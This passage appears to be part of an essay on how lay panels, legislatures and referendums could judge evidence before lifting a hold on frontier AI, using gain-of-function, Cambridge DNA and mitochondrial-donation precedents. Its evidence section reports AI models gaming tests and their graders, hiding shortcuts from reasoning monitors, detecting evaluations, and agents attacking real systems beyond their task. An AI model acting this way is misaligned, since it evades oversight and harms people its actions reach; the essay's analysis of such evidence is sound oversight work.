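The United States has tried something close to an expert-led resumption. Gain-of-function experiments can make viruses more infectious or more harmful, usually to find out which mutations health officials should watch for. In 2011, news emerged that teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012 and ended it themselves a year later.

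After several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House announced a second pause in October 2014. The government stopped funding new experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects at first, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, later exempted ten of them. The pause did not bind private or foreign laboratories that received no federal money.

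The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a government-appointed panel of outside specialists, led the review. NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to analyse the risks and benefits, and commissioned a separate paper on the ethics. The National Academies held two public meetings. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of the research was risky enough to need extra oversight. NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced the end of the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a new procedure for reviewing risky projects. Members of the public could attend meetings and submit comments, but neither they nor Congress voted on whether to resume. People outside the United States had even less say, although a pandemic would have affected them too.

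The experts never agreed on the size of the risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that for his own laboratory the figure was less than once in 33 billion years, which is at least three million times lower. He knew his laboratory's precautions better than anyone, but he also had the most to lose from a ban, so deferring to the person who knew most would have settled the dispute in his favour.

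The new procedure did not specify how much risk was acceptable. It required reviewers in the health department to check that a project's benefits justified its risks and that the project was ethically justifiable, both of which are moral judgments. The department kept the reviewers' names and discussions secret. In 2018 the reviewers approved work by both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups. The public found out in February 2019, when the journal *Science* reported the approvals.

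The COVID-19 pandemic then turned a specialist dispute into a partisan one, as members of Congress accused NIH of funding dangerous work in Wuhan without proper review. The advisory board recommended broader rules in 2023, and the government issued them in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before they took effect, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. He also told agencies to suspend such work elsewhere until the White House wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. The White House missed the deadline. That summer NIH moved to suspend dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis that many microbiologists did not consider dangerous.

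The lack of a public vote in 2017 does not fully explain this, because after a pandemic that killed millions, politicians would probably have reopened any settlement, even one that Congress had approved. One elected official imposed the 2025 order with little public deliberation and without waiting for a clear definition of what it covered. The clearest faults in the expert process were that approvals were secret and that NIH both funded the research and judged when to resume it. A government could have corrected both without a referendum.

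In 2025 the government could still pause the research again, because the resumed experiments had not caused a known outbreak and the laboratories still depended on federal grants. If an expert body ended a hold on frontier AI by mistake, it might not be possible to pause development again.

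## How non-experts can judge evidence that AI systems are aligned

The legislators, voters or citizens drawn by lot who act on an expert body's report about an AI system have to decide whether to believe it. When experts disagree, these non-experts have to decide which ones to believe, and few of them could check any expert's work. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks how a person could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

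The modern form of this problem comes from Goldman's *Experts* (2001), in which a novice has to choose between two rival experts. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none firm enough to rely on, and no time to become an expert. Goldman disagreed with the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. He pointed out that jurors who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could similarly use to judge experts who disagree: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, their credentials and other ratings by third parties, their interests and biases, and their track records.

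Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offered a checklist for judging scientists' claims that anyone with a high-school education and web access could use. Using it, a layperson asks whether each scientist is qualified, is honest, and answers other experts' criticisms, and then whether the scientists who pass these tests agree. Anderson tried the checklist on global warming and found it easy to use. In one survey of published climate papers, 75 percent endorsed or took for granted that humans were causing warming, and none rejected it. Many Americans still doubted it, which Anderson blamed on irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with their values.

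Alignment is a harder case because researchers have reached no such consensus. Anderson advises suspending judgment in that situation. A private person can do that for years, but a panel has to either keep the hold or end it, and suspending judgment in practice means keeping it.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, argues that judging the experts will not reliably move a doubtful novice to a better-justified view, and that philosophers should give up on the problem. Even if that is right, a panel has more options than a novice who must pick a side. It can ask both experts to run another test, or require precautions that make sense whichever expert is right.

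### What a panel would see

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A panel deciding whether to end a capability hold would probably have more to read, and the evidence would be mainly of four kinds.

Behavioural tests are the easiest evidence to follow. Testers give a model a task along with an opportunity to misbehave, such as a way to cheat or to switch off the software monitoring it, and record what it does. But a model may recognize the test and behave better than it otherwise would. As an invented example, suppose an aligned model passes 95 percent of the time and a misaligned one passes 20 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought a model was equally likely to be aligned or misaligned should be about 83 percent confident that it is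 aligned after it passes. If misaligned models can spot the test and pass 90 percent of the time, that confidence drops to about 51 percent, so passing provides almost no evidence of alignment. A panel therefore needs to know how often a misaligned model would have passed.

Testers also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but this reasoning can be misleading. Google found this while working on Gemini 4 Argon, the model whose safety testing is the subject of *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run, not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts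 in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Anyone who saw only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. Google's engineers could make this comparison because they had the solutions and a second run, so a panel should ask for both. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so the problem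 may well grow.

Researchers can also study a model's internal computation, which is probably harder for the model to fake than good behaviour. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to an idea, such as "this is a test", and then suppress them to see whether the model behaves differently. When Anthropic did this to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. But laypeople have to rely on researchers to tell them what a pattern means, and Rost notes that current methods identify individual features of a model without explaining its decisions.

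Incident reports describe what went wrong outside a planned test, and non-experts can understand them with little help. Amodei recounts a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Anyone can see why this is worrying. But incident reports only cover misbehaviour that somebody noticed, and the developer often writes the first account.

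*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It also found no attempt at concealment. A panel could reasonably accept the finding of misalignment, since it embarrasses the company, but ask for an outsider to read the logs before accepting the finding about concealment, which reassures the company's customers.

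A safety case combines the other evidence into one argument. It might claim that a model does not aim to cause harm, that monitors would catch it if it did, and that any damage would be small if they missed it. If each claim has an independent 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all three are false is 0.1 percent. But a model able to deceive its testers might also deceive its monitors and find a way around the limits on damage. If every failure had a single cause like this, that chance would be 10 percent. A panel could not calculate these figures, but it could ask whether one mistake would defeat several safeguards. It could start with the section of Google's report on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control.

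### What the experts' arguments reveal

Goldman distinguishes between esoteric statements, which only specialists can check, and exoteric ones, which anyone can. Most premises in an argument about alignment are esoteric. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence of who knows more.

He warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing much. Courtroom lawyers pay well for experts with a convincing manner. AI developers could afford them too, so a panel might do better to get the arguments in writing first.

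Anderson's more specific test is whether people keep repeating a claim after somebody has refuted it. In her example, a person who denies evolution says that no fossils show one species changing into another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the denier simply repeats the claim. A listener doesn't need to know anatomy to see that this is not an answer. The equivalent in AI would be a developer who responds to the objection that a model could have recognized it was being tested by saying that it passed 10,000 tests. A panel's staff could keep a public list of objections and record which ones had been answered.

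The method is much better for detecting evasion than error. If the denier had said that two of the whale's supposed ancestors were reptiles, the reply would have had the right form, and only someone who knew about fossils could have seen it was false. A developer with good scientists will nearly always have a reply of the right form.

### How much agreement and credentials count

Suppose an expert calls a safe model safe 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one safe 30 percent of the time. For someone who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, this expert's approval raises the probability that it is safe to 75 percent. Approval from a second, independent expert of the same quality raises it to 90 percent. If the second expert only repeats the first, the probability stays at 75 percent.

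Goldman worked out the general condition. Let *H* be the claim that the model is safe, and let *X* and *Y* be the two experts' endorsements of it. The second endorsement adds support only if

P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) > P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. That can happen if the second expert ran a separate experiment, or looked hard for flaws in the first expert's reasoning before accepting it. A guru's devoted followers add no evidence, however many there are. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting how many people hold a view is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. One reason for doubt is that people usually choose whom to follow, so a large following may itself be some evidence that the leader is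 reliable.

A panel should ask each expert, "What did you examine yourself?" One tester who had separate access to the model could add much more to a company's report than ten professors who have only read it. Laypeople can understand the answer to this question, but they would have trouble noticing if every tester had used the same flawed method.

Credentials are less useful for judging experts in alignment than in a mature field like climate science. Anderson ranks experts by their degrees, publications, citations and prizes, but alignment is a young field, few people have a doctorate in it, and much of the important work appears on the websites of companies and institutes. Anderson also counts bypassing peer review against a scientist, so a panel that followed her list strictly would mark down many of the people who know most about frontier models, including government testers.

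Top awards are also weak evidence of whose judgement to trust on AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most famous prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, yet LeCun sees far less danger in AI than the other two do. They won it for making AI work, which is a different skill from judging whether it is safe. Goldman also mentions Robyn Dawes, who in a 1994 critique questioned whether mental health professionals had much real expertise despite their qualifications.

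### When the experts have something to gain

A novice can usually find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with company funding. If both groups studied equally good drugs, about a third of the company-funded studies that avoided an unfavourable conclusion (33 of every 95) would have reached one with nonprofit funding. The true share could be smaller, since companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs.

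By that estimate, a panel should discount good news from an expert with a stake in the outcome, but not ignore it. Developers produce so much of the evidence about AI that a panel that ignored theirs would have very little left. Critics of the companies can have a stake too, such as a book to sell or a grant that depends on public alarm. The chapter *Living with Ignorance* asks whether people can rationally rely on testimony when every expert may be biased, and suggests that people are often in this situation.

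Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because it is harder for outsiders to see. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all exaggerate the strength of their results. If alignment researchers did this, a panel could ask statisticians or security engineers to review their work, since neither group depends on the same grants.

### Why track records run out

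Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to look up and see who was right. Novices who see many of someone's predictions like this come true can verify that person's expertise without acquiring it. They can also extend some trust to people trained by a proven expert.

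Alignment researchers have track records of predicting how existing models behave, and a panel should ask which of them foresaw the incidents of 2026. But nobody has a track record with systems more capable than people, and someone who predicts the behaviour of today's models well might fail completely with those systems.

Track records also provide little evidence about whose forecasts of rare catastrophes to trust. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 10 percent, a person who trusted them equally should favour the first by only 52 to 48 after a year without a catastrophe (0.99 against 0.90). After ten such years, the balance would still be just 72 to 28, and AI systems would have changed so much that the original forecasts might no longer apply. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence for the second expert, but people might not survive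 to use it.

### Evidence that must stay secret

Some alignment evidence is dangerous to publish, such as a description of an unfixed security hole or of how a model helped with a biological weapon. Even harmless test questions lose their value once they are public, because they end up in the training data of later models. Anderson counts it against scientists if they refuse to share data for no good reason. AI developers often have a good reason, but they could give the same reason to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. Amodei links to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as an example of informing the public, but the linked version is redacted.

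One solution is to show the panel everything and swear its members to secrecy, as American courts do with grand jurors. The rest of the public then faces the novice's problem again, because it has to trust the panel. The problem is milder, though, since citizens may find it easier to trust panel members with nothing to gain, such as a nurse or a bus driver, than a company's chief scientist.

In some British national security cases, the judge hears evidence that the person affected may not see, and a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, argues on that person's behalf. A panel judging AI alignment could similarly have a cleared critic who examines the secret material and reports whether the public summary is fair. The main weakness is that the government, which may want development to resume, grants the clearance. A court or the panel should choose the critic, and somebody other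 than the developer should decide what stays secret.

A panel also needs a rule for claims that no outsider has been able to check. Treating them as unproven seems right, because otherwise a developer could meet an exit criterion by keeping the weak part of its argument secret. This rule will sometimes delay a safe system.

### Putting experts on trial

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what later became known as the science court. Scientists on opposite sides of a dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine each other. The judges, scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the result, would publish a statement of the facts and leave elected politicians to decide what to do. A US presidential advisory group recommended an experiment in 1976, but the government never set up a permanent court. When the governor of Minnesota suggested one for a dispute about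 a high-voltage power line, the farmers and the utilities could not agree on what it should decide.

Kantrowitz's design depends on separating facts from values, which is difficult for the reasons that Rudner and Douglas gave. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revised the idea in *Politics and Expertise* (2021). In her version, ordinary citizens form the jury and the experts argue about both the facts and what to do, so the citizens hear how much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty and how much from values. This suits the resumption decision better, but it again requires novices to judge experts. It helps them that each expert has an opponent who knows where the weak points are.

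Cross-examination helps most when one side knows something the other would rather not discuss, and much less when both have missed the same thing. For example, at a hearing about a deceptive model, two sincere experts could argue over test results without realizing that the model had manipulated those results.

If the opposing sides choose the experts, a developer can pay for a large team, while a campaign group might find only one academic with a few hours to spare. A fair procedure would give both sides the same budget and, more importantly, the same access to the model. Giving both sides equal time can also mislead the panel, as it would if one climate scientist debated one person who denied global warming. The panel should therefore learn how many independent experts hold each view before the debate begins.

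Australian courts can have the two sides' experts meet before the hearing and write a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why. The experts then give evidence together and question each other directly. This arrangement reduces showmanship. For an AI panel, the joint statement could be the most valuable document, because it would replace hundreds of pages of technical evidence with a short list of disputes.

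### Making claims that anyone can check

Another approach is to turn claims that only experts can check into claims anyone can check, as happens when the date of a predicted eclipse arrives. Experts could predict the results of a test before anyone runs it, and the panel could score their predictions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose one expert gives an 80 percent chance that a new model will try to disable its monitor in at least one test, and another gives 10 percent. If the model does try, they score 0.04 and 0.81. A few dozen questions like this would show fairly well which experts understand current models.

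Forecasters' track records might not help non-experts decide whom to believe about extinction from AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with excellent records on ordinary questions gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3 percent. When the organizers later scored the short-term predictions, they found little connection between participants' accuracy and their views of the long-term danger.

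A panel can also judge evaluators by their results, without understanding their methods. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could use the model only as an ordinary customer would, did not. A neutral body could run such tests regularly by giving evaluators a batch of models, some of them deliberately misaligned, and publishing how many of those they caught. If evaluators cleared 90 percent of the aligned models and only 10 percent of the misaligned ones, their approval would raise a 50 percent chance that a model was aligned to 90 percent.

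This is probably the most useful of the remedies, because it provides the number that behavioural tests lack. Its weakness is that a person has to think of each planted flaw. A flaw that arises on its own in a more capable system could be much better hidden, so evaluators would probably do worse with real flaws than with planted ones.

Rewards for finding flaws can also help non-experts judge a system, since anyone can see that an attack has succeeded. They can attract people officials would not have thought to invite, like the outsiders in Finke's example who succeeded where paid testers had failed. But an unclaimed reward is good evidence only if many capable people tried and had enough access. The developer's own staff know the system best, and a bounty would have to be enormous to outweigh the value of their shares. Some systems would also be too dangerous to hand to strangers.

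Announcing the conditions for a decision in advance is the simplest way to let non-experts check it. AISI did this after its AI agents took sustained action against real people during a cybersecurity test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that the changes were in place and that most testing could resume. A layperson can compare the promises with the announcement. But AISI itself judged whether it had kept them, and a separate body should judge whether the conditions for ending a pause have been met.

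### AI advisers

An AI system could read every appendix, explain the statistics to each panel member at the right level and answer questions at any time. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed going further by having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one.

A 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues gave some support to the idea that debates between AI systems can help non-experts judge claims. People answered questions about a story they could not read, while two AI systems that could read it argued for different answers. People who saw the debate were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those who did not. However, the debaters could quote the story, with software confirming that the quotations were real, and each question had a known answer. A debate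 about whether a new model is aligned would have neither advantage.

The bigger problem is that the AI advisers might have the same faults the panel is trying to detect. A misaligned adviser could judge a similar system too leniently or leave out the most important objection. Choosing advisers from several companies helps only partly, because their errors are probably correlated. Google's report treats harmful manipulation as a risk to test for, and a panel should see the results of those tests before it lets a model brief it. Rost adds that oversight can be reversed when one side is far more capable, since the adviser may understand the panel much better than the panel understands the adviser.

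AI advisers would be safest in jobs where people can check the result. If a model flags a contradiction between pages 30 and 70 of a safety case, anyone can check those pages without having to trust the model. But the value of a model's assessment that the safety case is sound depends heavily on whether the model is trustworthy. Older and weaker models would also make better advisers than the newest ones, because people have had longer to learn how they fail.

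### The Cambridge citizens' board

A group of laypeople once had to judge a scientific dispute about safety while the research was on hold. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that this recombinant DNA might create new diseases. They voluntarily halted certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on terms for resuming (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Scientists, politicians and the public then argued angrily for years.

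The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held two public hearings in the summer of 1976. It then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. These experiments needed P3 or P4 laboratories, the two highest of four containment levels. The council also set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards.

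The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had suggested a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two sides would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others wanted a board of scientists. He rejected that too, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views.

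He instead chose nine residents, none of whom did recombinant DNA research. They included a nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor who was in business, a former city councillor and a community volunteer. Three members had some expertise: the city's health commissioner, who was the board's first chair; a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases; and Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, who had studied the philosophy of science.

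Sullivan gave the members the federal safety guidelines and a large amount of material from both sides. They could hire consultants, see laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' safety committees. Over about four months, they spent more than 100 hours in meetings and heard from scientists on both sides. They also staged a mock trial in which the scientists were the advocates and the members were the jury.

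In January 1977, the board recommended allowing P3 research under the federal guidelines, with some additional restrictions. It took most of these from other groups that had studied the research, the Harvard Crimson reported. *City Council Approves DNA Research* (Dalton) reports that the council made the proposals law in February. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring specific safety training for laboratory workers and seats for technicians on the universities' safety committees. The city also created a permanent committee to oversee the research. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that three former board members advised the committee that December to conduct a broad review.

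Scientists on both sides praised the board. The biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, said that it had done a "highly successful job educating itself", and Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. The feared epidemics never came, the federal government relaxed its rules, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. That outcome is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because if the danger was never real, almost any decision to proceed would have turned out well. The respect of both sides is better evidence, and so is the board's choice of precautions that were reasonable given what people knew in 1977.

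The board succeeded partly because it avoided Goldman's problem. It asked what precautions would make the research acceptable if the critics might be right, so it did not have to decide which scientists were right about the hazard. A nurse and an engineer could contribute a lot to a discussion of precautions. An AI panel could do the same for a single training run. It could require an isolated data centre, outside monitors with the power to stop the run, and a plan for deleting the model.

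Containment is much harder to judge for AI than for bacteria. A model, unlike bacteria, may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A board member could ask what would happen to a P3 laboratory in a fire (the city manager's letter lists this question) and understand the answer, but a capable model might escape through a software flaw that nobody present had imagined. Harvard and MIT also had less at stake than companies whose value depends on the next model. The Cambridge board represented only Cambridge, although a new disease would have spread well beyond the city.

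A hold would make frontier AI easier for a lay panel to study. Frontier models change so quickly that laypeople who spent four months studying one might finish just as its successor appeared. During a hold, the panel could learn about systems whose capabilities stayed stable, and the experts it questioned would have time to repeat a test whose result was in doubt.

If the hold were removed altogether, a panel would have few precautions left to require, so unlike the Cambridge board, it would have to decide which experts were right.

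## Legislatures and referendums as the deciding body

The Cambridge citizens' board only gave advice. The elected city council imposed the moratorium and later set the terms for the research to continue. A national legislature could likewise control a capability hold. It could vote on resumption itself, let an expert body decide but keep the power to overrule it, or set a date when the hold ends unless members renew it.

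### What happens if the legislature does nothing

If a hold lasts until the legislature votes to end it, inaction keeps it in place. Ending debate on most bills in the US Senate takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators could normally block resumption even if the House of Representatives, the president and every alignment researcher supported it.

Inaction has the opposite effect if an expert body decides and the legislature can only overrule it. Congress closed military bases this way in five rounds between 1988 and 2005, because members fought to save the bases in their own districts. An independent commission drew up a list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list, which it never did. The president could veto such a resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If a president and an expert body both wanted to resume AI development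 under this rule, they would need the support of only 34 senators instead of 60, although Congress would formally have the last word under either rule.

If a hold on frontier AI development has an expiry date, it ends unless the legislature renews it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A hold on AI could lapse the same way, without anybody having judged the alignment evidence. This is a realistic worry, since in autumn 2025 Congress went 43 days without passing the budget needed to keep the government open.

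With an expiry date, legislators have to justify each extension, which partly answers the complaint that an open-ended hold imposes deaths by default. A law could get most of this benefit more safely by requiring a vote by a fixed date and extending the hold for, say, six months if the legislature missed the deadline.

### What legislators can do that experts cannot

Voters can find out how their representatives voted and remove them, which they can't do with the members of an expert body. Legislators can also bargain, for example by allowing a one-step increase in capability in exchange for a levy on developers, help for workers who lose their jobs, or cheap medical AI for poorer countries. An expert body has no authority to offer these things, and voters in a referendum can't amend the question. Legislators who are very worried about safety can also give up something else they want in exchange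 for another year of testing, so the outcome partly reflects how strongly people feel.

A legislature can also make its decision binding. It can back a hold with criminal penalties, forbid an agency to approve training runs above the limit, and order company executives to produce documents and testify under oath. A president who wanted to let development resume early would then have to get the law changed or break it.

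Accountability works better for some mistakes than others. Voters can punish legislators who keep a hold on development for too long, but nobody will be left to punish them if they end it too soon and everyone dies. The risk of dying gives legislators a strong reason to be careful, but the people who run AI companies have the same reason.

### Money, parties and expertise

The gains from resuming would go disproportionately to a few companies that can afford to lobby for it. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million. One of its main targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Bores's bid for Congress failed, as Gold (2026) notes in *The public wants a say in AI development*. The fund may not have caused his defeat, but others considering a vote against the industry will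 have noticed it. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. Neither side's spending makes legislators more likely to judge a safety case correctly.

Party conflict, like a bad expert, could give legislators a reason to reach a conclusion before they see the evidence. In a September 2026 CBS News poll, 68 percent of Democrats but only 41 percent of Republicans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). If the gap widens, a vote to resume could depend more on who won the last election than on test results.

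Few legislators have technical training, and the US Congress made this problem worse in 1995 when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment. The office, set up in 1972, gave members technical advice that did not come from lobbyists or the executive branch. Restoring such an office would cost very little compared with what is at stake, though its staff would be no better than other experts at working out a deceptive model's goals. Most voters think that neither Congress nor the administration takes the risks of AI seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos survey quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

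### How Parliament lifted a ban on altering embryos

The British Parliament handled its 2015 vote on mitochondrial donation better than these weaknesses would suggest. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and contain a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in that DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. To prevent this, doctors can move the main DNA from the mother's egg, or from a newly fertilized one, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, and a girl can pass the donor's mitochondria to her children.

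British law banned clinics from starting a pregnancy with an egg or embryo altered in this way. When Parliament updated the law in 2008, it allowed ministers to propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, which would take effect only if both Houses approved. Parliament had therefore settled who would decide years before the techniques were ready, and the ban would stay in place if no decision was made.

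The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility clinics, convened a panel of scientists that reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe but wanted further experiments before anyone treated patients. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory group, concluded in 2012 that the treatment would be ethical if it proved safe and effective enough.

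The Authority also consulted the public in 2012 through workshops, a representative survey, open meetings and an online questionnaire. Participants in the workshops and survey were broadly supportive, but more of the people who chose to fill in the questionnaire were opposed than in favour. People with strong objections were more likely to respond to the questionnaire, so treating it as a vote would have given the opposite result to the survey.

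On 3 February 2015 the House of Commons approved the exception by 382 votes to 128 after a 90-minute debate. The parties allowed a free vote, which kept party conflict out of the decision. In the House of Lords three weeks later, Lord Deben proposed delaying the change until a committee of both Houses had examined it. The Lords rejected his proposal by 280 to 48 and then approved the exception without a further count.

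Members could not amend the text, so there was little of the bargaining that is supposedly an advantage of legislatures. The government also influenced the debate by adopting a definition of genetic modification that excluded mitochondrial donation. Robert Winston, a fertility specialist who supported the treatment, said that of course it was genetic modification.

Parliament had accepted the treatment in principle, but the Authority still had to license each clinic and approve each patient, after checking that her children would face a significant risk of serious disease. The Authority waited for a fourth scientific review, which recommended cautious use in December 2016, and licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in March 2017. By July 2025 the Newcastle team had reported eight births.

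In the United States, a hold on the same treatment expires each year unless Congress renews it. In December 2015 Congress added a clause to its annual spending law that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an embryo whose inheritable DNA has been altered. Congress has repeatedly renewed the clause. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee soon put it back. The expiry date was supposed to force regular debate, but Congress rarely debates a short clause in a huge spending bill.

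The British procedure would suit decisions about single training runs. A legislature could decide that supervised runs up to a certain size are acceptable, and a regulator could then judge each application. The procedure would be much less suited to lifting a hold completely. Parents choose mitochondrial donation for their own child, and the regulator can stop after one bad result, whereas lifting a hold could affect everyone and might be hard to reverse. Parliament's authority was also limited to the UK. In 2016 a New York doctor announced the first birth from one of these techniques, which his team had carried out in Mexico, where no law forbade it. For AI, a similar gap in one country's law could endanger everyone else.

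### What a yes-or-no question can settle

A referendum takes the decision away from legislators who owe favours to donors or party leaders. It can show whether most voters accept one fixed proposal, but voters can't easily use it to choose between several ways of ending a hold.

Suppose 40 percent of voters most want to keep a hold, with a one-step increase in capability as their second choice. Another 25 percent most want the one-step increase, with the hold second, and the remaining 35 percent most want to remove the limit, with the one-step increase second. A referendum on removing the limit fails by 65 to 35, so the hold continues, but a referendum on raising the limit by one step passes by 60 to 40. Voters have the same preferences and vote honestly in both cases, so whoever chooses the question can determine the result.

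Sweden offered its voters more options in 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The ballot had three proposals, but all of them would eventually phase out nuclear power, so people who wanted to keep it permanently had nothing to vote for. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for closing the last reactor. Sweden still runs six reactors, and in 2010 parliament voted to let companies replace old ones with new ones.

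Small changes in wording can also matter. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the government planned to ask whether the country should remain a member, with "yes" and "no" as the answers. The independent Electoral Commission advised that this could favour staying and proposed "remain" and "leave" instead, which the government accepted. A referendum on AI would need a similar independent body, with power over the substance of the question as well as its wording.

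Neutral wording may be impossible for a question about risk. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that a programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, but only 22 percent did when the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die. A ballot could likewise describe the same AI system as having a 95 percent chance of being safe or a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Printing both descriptions would help, but each campaign would repeat only the one that supported its side.

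Companies can spend money to influence referendums as well as legislators. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million supporting a California ballot measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors, and it passed with roughly 59 percent of the vote.

Many countries also require a minimum level of participation, so that a small, motivated group can't decide for everyone. Italy generally requires half the electorate to take part, so opponents of a proposal can do better by staying home than by voting no, which would help make the result valid. Taiwan avoids this by setting a minimum for yes votes instead of turnout. Yes votes must outnumber no votes and equal at least a quarter of the electorate. Until they reach that quarter, not voting has the same effect as voting no.

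### Taiwan's votes on restarting a nuclear plant

Taiwan held a referendum on 23 August 2025 about Maanshan, the last of its nuclear plants to close. The ballot asked whether the plant should keep operating if regulators confirmed no safety concern, although it had already shut down when its last reactor's licence expired in May. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) gives the result as 4,341,432 yes votes, or 74 percent of valid ballots, against roughly 1.5 million no votes. The proposal still failed because Taiwan's rule requires yes votes from a quarter of the electorate, and the yes votes came to only 21.7 percent, about 660,000 short.

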